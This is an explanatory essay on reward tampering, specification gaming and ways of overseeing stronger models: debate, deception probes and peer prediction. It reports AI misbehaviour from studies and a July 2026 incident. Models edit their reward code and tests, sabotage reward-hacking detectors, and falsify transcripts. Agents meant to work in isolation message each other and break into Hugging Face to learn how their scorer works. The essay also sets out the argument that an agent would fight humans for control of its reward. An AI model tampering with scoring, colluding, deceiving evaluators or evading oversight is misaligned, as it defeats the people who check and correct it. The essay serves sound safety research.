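A developer who distrusts users' approval could use a program to do the scoring instead. Flattery and persuasion don't work on a program, but a learner could still get a high score by interfering with the computer the program runs on, the records it reads, or the rules its programmers wrote for what to accept. Researchers disagree about whether training gives a learner a reason to look for ways to interfere, or only makes it repeat whatever earned reward before.

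### The case that a capable agent will take over its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its own reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may depend on the number on the box, as the designers intend, or on the number that reaches the camera. The agent can find out which is correct by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward rises to 1, and the agent then has a reason to keep the card there.

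Even an agent that thinks the second explanation is unlikely has a reason to run this test. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives that explanation a 1 percent chance, the box shows 0.6 and 10,000 steps remain. By running the test, the agent loses at most one step's reward of 0.6. If the second explanation is right, the card adds 0.4 reward per step, so the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40. The agent would skip the test only if it gave the second explanation a chance below about 1 in 6,700.

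The argument rests on six assumptions, which in plain words are:

- The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up explanations for what it observes.
- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- Testing the two explanations costs little according to either of them.
- An agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
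- An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions extend the argument from the card to people. People would take the card away, so the agent has a reason to stop them, and if both assumptions hold, it will probably succeed. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would then outcompete people for resources such as energy and leave none for growing food.

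Critics could attack several of the six assumptions, and the fifth plainly fails for a program that can only move chess pieces. But most often they doubt that training produces the kind of agent all six presuppose, one that forms theories about where its reward comes from and plans to get as much of it as possible.

### The case that reward does not become the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner objects that training will not mainly produce reward optimizers, which he defines as systems that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A robot trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred getting the reward without the pizza to eating the pizza without the reward.

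His reason is that in policy-gradient training the reward only determines how much each update strengthens the computations the network has just performed. If the robot gets a reward after finishing a pizza, the update strengthens the computations that recognized the pizza and moved towards it. Those computations are about pizza, so the robot comes to care about reward itself only if thoughts about reward were already helping to produce its actions and could be strengthened. On this view, an agent trained in front of Cohen's box would have learned to do whatever raised the number in training. If it never happened to cover the camera, no update made it more likely to do so, and it has no general desire to find out what causes its reward.

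In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, a common choice for language models. By contrast, a planner that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is designed to seek reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted to an online forum, names the pseudonymous writer gwern as the critic who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Both sides may therefore be right about different systems. It remains unclear how to classify a language model that has learned to plan in writing.

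In a later essay on his website, TurnTrout, Turner also withdraws one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought a system would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it could know what reward was. But a language model has already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, including many stories in which clever AI systems pursue it, and it may imitate them. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He would accept that he was wrong if a published result showed a system that, across varied tasks, chooses reward over task completion in more than 70 percent of clear choices and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The result would not count if anyone had instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.

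This would be hard to show from what a model writes. As Turner points out, when a model writes about doing something "to get higher reward", the phrase may only mean doing well. The model may also be imitating how AI systems talk in its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

### Misleading outputs need no such goal

Turner separates reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a system finds unintended ways to produce outputs that score well, such as a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. He thinks almost everything people call reward hacking is specification gaming. If he is right, evaluators are no safer, because he also thinks frontier models do it often.

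On his own account of training, when an evaluator approves a convincing wrong answer, that strengthens the computations that produced it, whether or not the network represents an evaluator. This is enough to explain how the models Wen and colleagues trained came to write wrong programs that people accepted.

The two accounts predict different behavior after the developer repairs the scorer. A system that has only learned to exploit one faulty test gains nothing from doing so anymore, and further training should gradually remove the habit, whereas a reward optimizer looks for another fault. But a system that has earned reward on hundreds of different tasks by finding gaps in how people checked them may have learned a broader habit of looking for a gap whenever a task is hard. From outside, that would look very much like wanting the reward.

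### Tampering with the rule and tampering with its inputs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues assume the pessimistic case and ask how to build a reward-maximizing agent that has no reason to tamper. They distinguish two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the rule that turns information into reward, for instance by rewriting the code or influencing the feedback used to train that rule. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the rule alone and falsifies the information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. If the evaluator is a programmer, persuading them that tests are a waste of time is closer to tampering with the reward function, while hiding a failed test from them is tampering with the inputs.

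Their remedy for the first kind is current-reward optimization. At time k, an ordinary agent tries to maximize

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state at a later time t and Θₜ is whatever reward function is in force by then. An agent that can change Θₜ can therefore raise the total. The redesigned agent maximizes

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

and so judges every future state by the function it has now.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds, but by mistake the agent starts with a reward function that gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. A user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on a tile. With two rocks and one diamond, an ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and pushes everything in, for a reward of 3 per step. A current-reward agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond's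 value, because it scores that plan with diamonds still at −1. Pushing everything in therefore scores 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 2 it gets from the rocks alone.

This agent still has the wrong goal, and whether the user can correct it depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user, because its future self would gather diamonds, which it now counts as a loss. If it plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave the choice to designers, since the first agent protects a good reward function from accidents while the second lets people repair a bad one.

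The second result requires that the reward depend only on the state of the world, and that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. Without the second condition, an agent that could win people's cooperation by showing them a friendlier reward function would have a reason to adopt one.

Current-reward optimization does not stop an agent from feeding its reward function false inputs. If the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens, the current reward function will reward them just as a later one would. One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, so that the function can withhold reward from an agent that has covered its lens. In principle such a function exists for any task that some fixed policy can do reliably, because it could reward only that policy, but a designer who could write down the policy would hardly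 need to train an agent. The other remedy is to reward the agent according to where it believes the diamonds are, since sticking a picture on the lens does not change that belief. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can manipulate the reading.

These designs suit agents that score their plans with an explicit reward function. A language model trained by policy gradients usually has no such function to hold fixed, so decoupled approval, which changes the training feedback, is easier to apply. The designs also do not prevent specification gaming, since an agent can score well on a bad reward function without tampering with anything. According to the paper, developers are unlikely to be able to rely on isolating or encrypting the reward process forever, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

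### Training studies from 2024 and 2025

Denison and colleagues tested for tampering directly in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, beginning with flattery of users' political views. Then they gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could alter the code that computed its reward. They reported that it did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, and that in 7 of these it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. Turner gives a lower count for the same study, 8 in 33,000, but both rates are below 0.2 percent. Turner takes this as support for his view, because the model rarely tampered even though the researchers had steered it towards tampering. However, a comparison model without the training on gaming never tampered, so a little of the trained model's learning did carry over.

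Anthropic's next study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), found much wider effects. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to show more misbehaviour of quite different kinds in tests, such as cooperating with hackers. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

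One remedy that bears on the dispute about goals was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model kept cheating, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards and the cheating were much the same whether or not the model was told this, yet it generalized differently, apparently because the cheating had been described to it as acceptable. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever computations were at work rather than giving the system a goal. The claim is not very reassuring, since the computations at work when the model was not told this were ones nobody would want to strengthen.

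### The July 2026 incident

Both studies staged their tests, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating tried to defeat a scorer without anyone having arranged it. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running under reduced safeguards. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk.

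The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a secret string. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible, though none were meant to be. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

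Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without solving it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these strings for a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a model would read their transcripts and reject any that had cheated. They spent days trying to get past this check, which did not exist. They broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked.

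The investigators had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 expressed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for around 60 percent, and interest in solutions or earlier attempts was the main motive for roughly 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

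This resembles the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predicted, because the agents formed a theory about what produced their score, ran experiments to test it and tried to interfere with the scoring. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but usually went ahead anyway. However, the behaviour does not meet Turner's test, because an agent with an impossible task never had the choice between doing the task without credit and getting credit without doing it. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scorer worked, which is odd for a system whose main goal is its own reward. Many of them had already concluded that they were likely to fail, though, so they may not have thought they were giving up much. The score also came from an evaluation, where a high mark would not normally change the model.

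Habits from training explain the behaviour at least as well. According to NASCUS's *The Inside Story on Why OpenAI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), agents in training had already found a way to communicate in May and got help with difficult tasks, including some they could not solve without hacking or other misbehaviour. If any of them earned reward this way, training made the behaviour more likely. Willison (2026) suspects the training run is the key to what went wrong, and the contents of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* list reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluations. But the outside investigators had no mandate to study how training produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced it.

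### What automatic scoring leaves exposed

The agents could not influence, charm or wear out the ExploitGym scorer as they might a human evaluator, because it had no standards to shift, had no patience to exhaust and did not read explanations. They seem to have treated the scorer as their opponent and people as largely irrelevant. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

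The other routes stayed open. The table sorts what the agents tried by the kinds of fault described above.

| What the agents tried | Kind of fault | How far they got by July 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the right answer without doing the task | Gaming | Succeeded, but thought that the scorer would reject it |
| Replace the program under attack with an easier one | False input | Built easier versions, but never saw them take the original's place |
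| Falsify the record of their own actions | False input | Altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts studied, in obvious tests |
| Interfere with the scoring process | Tampering with the rule | Learned a little about how it ran |

The first row is the old boat-race problem. The scorer rewarded the string, as designed, but agents could obtain the string without the skill it was meant to prove. A natural repair is to add the check that the agents imagined, a model that reads each transcript and judges how the agent got its answer. This would have caught the simplest cheat. It would also have made the transcript part of the reward channel, when agents were already learning to falsify transcripts. Like other evaluators, the model could then be misled by a plausible story.

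Automatic scoring also depends on people's judgement outside the scoring itself. Someone has to decide that a task is possible, and here that decision was wrong about a third of the time, so many agents had no honest way to pass. Someone also has to investigate when the scorer's verdict is in doubt. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and transcripts that often ran to many millions of tokens each, so they handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk told The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the main trouble with the analysis was that it was "very credulous". The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

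## Evaluators who run out of time

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had far more transcripts than they could read. A learner can put its evaluators in the same position without making any false statements, by producing more work than they can check or work that takes more time to check than they have. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems write anything that experts could not understand.

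### The penalty that partial checking requires

Suppose evaluators check a random share p of a learner's outputs, and every check shows whether the output is good or bad. Compared with doing the work properly, a bad output gains the learner g if nobody checks it and costs it L if somebody does. On average it brings

(1 − p)g − pL

so bad work stops paying once

L ≥ g × (1 − p)/p

If evaluators check 50 percent of outputs, the penalty for bad work only has to match the gain from it. At 10 percent coverage, the penalty has to be 9 times the gain. If output then doubles and the evaluators check no more than before, coverage falls to 5 percent and the penalty has to be 19 times the gain. A developer who leaves the penalty at 9 times the gain, g, now rewards bad work by an average of 0.95g − 0.05 × 9g = 0.5g per bad output.

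Unreliable checks have the same effect as fewer checks. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task, with ten minutes for each program, caught only about 52 percent of the trained model's wrong ones. With checks like that, 10 percent coverage is worth only 5.2 percent, and the penalty has to be about 18 times the gain. (Peer prediction, which scores evaluators' reports against one another, is an attempt to manage without reliable checks.)

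Developers can't always raise the penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and honest work earns h on average, an unchecked bad output can gain at most 1 − h and a caught one can lose at most h, so the formula gives p ≥ 1 − h. On easy tasks where honest work earns 0.9, checking 10 percent of outputs is enough. On hard tasks where it earns 0.5, which usually take longest to check, evaluators have to check half the outputs.

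This problem matters only if unchecked work earns a reward. If a developer decides how many answers the learner writes, and trains only on those that somebody checked, the learner has no reason to write more. The size of each answer is harder to control. If the programmer with 15 minutes to review 4,000 lines can read only 400, she has a 90 percent chance of missing a single flaw at a random place. She would have read all of a 200-line submission. Training will then favour long submissions over short ones with the same flaw. She could refuse to approve anything she hasn't finished reading, but then a job that needs 4,000 lines would never earn a reward.

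### What a random sample can reveal

Sampling works much better for finding out whether a learner often produces bad work. If a share f of its outputs is bad, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

This formula does not depend on the total number of outputs. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that 17 checks give a 99 percent chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work is bad, and 90 checks when 5 percent is. By the same formula, a developer would need to read 228 random conversations to have that chance of catching a chatbot that, like those Williams and colleagues trained, encourages harm with 2 percent of its users. That is a modest number, but whoever reads them has to recognize the harm. Finding a fault that affects one output in a thousand would take about 4,600 checks.

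Bodkin and colleagues want to use such samples to test the evaluators. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research that AI systems helped produce and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that research. The proposal responds to reports from several leading developers that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code, and to a statement by one OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, that he barely looks at raw code anymore. The audits, which are still only a proposal, could show that an approval meant little, but somebody would still have to find the flaws in the work.

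### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how this kind of load affects review comes from a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

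| Measure | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company had also grown, so total pull requests increased by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers increased by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and approved most of the extra work with little discussion.

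If a review counts as a check only when the reviewer leaves a comment, the share of work checked fell from 39 to 21 percent, and the penalty needed to deter bad work rose from 1.6 to 3.8 times the gain from doing it. The real change may be smaller, because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add, and the automated reviews presumably caught some faults.

The merge rate and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones both fell slightly. He and colleagues take these small changes as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is especially weak evidence because it would also stay steady if reviewers had become more lenient.

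AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging than comparable ones, but they didn't go through more rounds of review. Other studies differ on how much attention such code gets. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people had written with AI in the open-source projects it studied closed without any explicit review.

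The study by He and colleagues shows that overloaded reviewers approve more work without comment, which a learner could exploit if the reviewers' approval were its reward. But the study examined developers using commercial AI tools, not the training of those tools, and the demand for more pull requests came from the company's target. It is therefore not evidence about a learner's incentives, and it does not show that any learner has exploited overloaded reviewers or that paid raters comparing chatbot answers would respond to overload in the same way.

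### Debate as a way to save the judge's time

An evaluator would use her time better if someone told her which part to check. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate for this purpose in 2018. Two models argue before a judge who is less capable than either, and whatever reward one model gains, the other loses.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large pull request. One model writes the code, and another claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and its opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number. If each round halves the part in dispute, 20 rounds reduce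 an argument of a million steps to a single step.

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that the honest debater often can't. In their experiments, people debated physics questions before human judges, and dishonest debaters could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but could only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge could not distrust all long arguments, because honest ones were often long too. Checking a few steps would not help much either, since almost every step of the dishonest argument was correct. This became known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

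Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate how a dishonest debater can overload an honest one. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of these claims is false. To find out which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. The honest debater therefore cannot tell the judge where the error is.

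### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover–estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim up in turn. A human judges the small claim at the end. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, and is positive if the prover named the right direction and negative if it named the wrong one.

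Suppose there are ten subclaims, and both models know that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator can give each a 90 percent chance of being true and still be certain that they are not all true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error there is at most 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from obfuscation, because it is rewarded for showing where the estimator is wrong, and it doesn't know where that is either.

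Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward in this way without needing vastly more computation than the prover. The amount of extra computation depends on the number of subclaims per round, q, because their bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The proof that an honest prover can win requires its argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works, but five of those 20, chosen at random, are wrong. Each favourable study has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to be lost. The paper measures this with a number ρ, which is 4 here because the doubt about the conclusion can be four times the doubt about each study.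 In an argument with ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10.

The protocol saves much work over writing out the full argument only when ρ is far below q, so it suits conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence better than long chains of reasoning. But q also has to be small to keep the computation manageable. For the 30 studies, the factor in the bound would be 2⁹⁰. A practical estimator might need far less computation than the bound allows, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

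The honest prover loses if the only arguments for a correct answer are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer kind of error, because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability.

### Debate with weak judges

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler kind of debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, and how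 often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
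| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, although the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those pairs, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often. This is the more important error to reduce in training, because accepted wrong answers earn a reward. The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

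Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the last two pairs. Those judges checked less when they had a critic, so the critic replaced some of their effort instead of directing it. This explanation is plausible but far from established, because it rests on only five pairs.

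The critic's opening statement produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. That is encouraging for evaluators with little time, since one critique is much quicker than a full debate. But the judges were all models, and nobody trained a learner on their verdicts. A learner trained on them might find wrong answers that the critic also misses.

### Winning with true statements

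A debater's reward depends on the verdict, but its arguments can also affect the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many ways to win a debate with accurate claims. A debater can choose which true facts to mention, and in what order, to serve some other purpose. For example, it might defend a sound program by describing real cases in which writing tests wasted a programmer's time. The judge would be right to approve the program but might then be more willing to approve untested code from someone else.

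In the formal model, a debater reports a series of probabilities and can be slightly inaccurate without losing the debate. By shifting each probability slightly in one direction, it can give the judge information about a hidden variable that has nothing to do with the question. The amount of information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until the variable is fully revealed. Halving the permitted shift therefore cuts the information to a quarter, but making the debate four times as long restores it.

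The verdict in this model stays correct. The model measures the information a judge receives, not whether she comes to believe anything false, so it does not show how far framing would mislead a real judge. Holland and colleagues propose having the opponent look for small errors that persist over several rounds. This might catch a debater that slightly distorts its numbers, but it would be harder to apply to one that only chooses among true examples.

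### Sending suspicious answers to better evaluators

The share of bad outputs that evaluators check matters most in the penalty formula. Evaluators can raise this share without working longer if they know which outputs look suspicious. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe that reads a model's internal activity for signs of lying. Answers that the probe flags go to an expensive evaluator, and the rest go to a cheap one.

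Suppose 100 answers out of 1,000 are deceptive, and the probe flags 90 of them along with 3 percent of the truthful ones. The human evaluator then has 117 answers to check. If her judgement is always right, a penalty of about a ninth of the gain from deception is enough to deter it. If she checked 117 answers at random instead, the penalty would have to be about 7.5 times the gain.

The experiment used simulated evaluators. The cheap one preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73 percent of the time, while the expensive one preferred a flagged lie 12 percent of the time. The researchers used these choices to train Llama models of different sizes. With the probe set to catch 99 percent of lies, undetected lies made up 34 percent of answers after training for the smallest model, which had one billion parameters, and 14 percent for the largest, which had 405 billion.

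This trend may be due as much to the models as to the escalation. Larger models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think this outweighed the tendency of larger reward models to learn the cheap evaluator's preference for undetected lies more accurately. The expensive evaluator also made little difference. When the researchers left her out and penalized every flagged answer, about as much deception remained, so the probe seems to have been responsible for most of the reduction.

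The probe's accuracy depended heavily on its training data. When trained on the same kind of conversations, it flagged fewer than 3 percent of truthful answers while catching 90 percent of lies, except in the smallest models. After training on a different dataset, it had to flag more than 30 percent of truthful answers from Alibaba's Qwen models to catch the same share of lies. At 30 percent, the expensive evaluator in the example would receive 360 answers instead of 117, and three quarters of them would be truthful.

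The lies in this experiment were also easier for a probe to detect, because the model had the true facts in its instructions and contradicted or concealed them. A model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign of the error, as Wen and colleagues' experiment suggested. A mistaken answer that is not a lie could therefore go to the cheap evaluator, however convincing or hard to check it was.

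## Weaker evaluators checking stronger models

Sending a suspicious answer to a better evaluator works only while a better evaluator exists. If a learner is stronger than anyone who could check it, the developer has to get a useful reward from weaker evaluators, perhaps by comparing several models' answers. This comparison requires no answer key, but the models must make different mistakes, and language models make many of the same ones.

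### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction comes from research on crowdsourcing, where organizers often cannot check the answers they collect. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to score language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the predictor, then estimates how likely one of them, the target, was to write what it wrote. It does this twice, first without help and then after reading the answer of a second model, the source. The source's score is

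log P(target | source) − log P(target)

Suppose the predictor initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.25. If reading the source's answer raises this to 0.5, the source scores log 2, or +0.69. If it lowers the probability to 0.125, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is the average of its scores as a source.

The predictor can be much weaker than the models it scores because it only has to detect how one model's answers relate to another's, not solve the problem itself. In the experiments, it first received three earlier questions and both models' answers to them.

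Agreement on an unexpected answer earns more than agreement on an expected one, so this isn't a majority vote. In an invented example, 80 percent of models believe X and the rest believe Y. If a model believes X, 85 percent of the others also believe X, but if it believes Y, only 60 percent of the others believe X. The predictor has these figures. The table shows the reward a model that believes Y can expect if the others answer honestly.

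| Its answer | Score if the target says X (60%) | Score if the target says Y (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y, honestly | −0.29 | +0.69 | +0.10 |
| X, to fit in | +0.06 | −0.29 | −0.08 |

The honest answer does better on average even though most of the other models disagree with it.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 assumes that all the models and predictors share one prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for who will believe what. Under this assumption, if everyone else reports honestly, no model can raise its average score by misreporting its belief. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher average score.

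Real models have different training data and so different priors. Theorem 2 allows for this by drawing each prior at random from one population and limiting how much the priors can vary. With enough participants and enough predictors, lying gains a model at most ε on average, with probability 1 − δ. Each of the two pools must have at least this many members:

(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ)

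In this formula, I is the limit on how much one model's answer can change the probability of another's, L is the limit on how far two priors can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If both limits are a factor of two, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and each question has four options, the formula requires about 1,000 participants and 1,000 predictors. With the same limits, free-text answers of up to 1,023 characters require more than a million of each. The appendix refers to a version with ε² in place of ε, which would require still more. These numbers are sufficient, and fewer might work, but Qiu and colleagues trained a model with four participants and one predictor, so the theorem offers little direct support for their results.

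Honesty here means reporting one's own belief, which may be false. Suppose four models share a misconception that the predictor did not expect. Seeing one model's answer might raise the predictor's probability for the others' answers from 0.25 to 0.5, so all four would score +0.69 without lying. A fifth model that answered correctly could lower that probability from 0.25 to 0.125 and score −0.69. Qiu and colleagues argue that better-informed models should do well anyway, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others went wrong. But here the predictor has to guess the others' mistakes from the correct answer, which a very small model may be unable to do.

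Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. Suppose every model answers yes-or-no questions with the opposite of what it believes, and the predictor expects this. Each answer is still as useful for predicting the others, so the scores do not change. This is another form of the mirror environment in the no-free-lunch theorem. Models that learned ordinary English are unlikely to all reverse their answers at once by accident, but the theorems cover only a model that lies alone, not models that cooperate.

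### Experiments with very small predictors

To test the method as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore the accuracy with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of answers. This method trains the model to make the answer with the high peer-prediction score in each pair more likely and the one with the low score less likely. The predictor had only 0.135 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a model judge's marks, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

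The pairs came from four copies of the same Llama model, one of which the researchers had told to deceive. The honest copies outnumbered the deceptive copy and shared almost all their knowledge, which should make the deceptive copy easy to spot. The pairs were also fixed in advance, whereas a learner that kept writing new answers and receiving new scores would have more chances to find answers that predict the others well for reasons other than honesty.

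In a separate test, the researchers compared how well peer prediction and model judges that scored each answer from 1 to 10 separated honest answers from deceptive ones. The judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the predictor's size.

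Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror who hears from an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror depends on the informant and is badly misled by a lie, which hurts the informant more. This comparison explains why a strong predictor might be less useful, but it doesn't explain all of the following results. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

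| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

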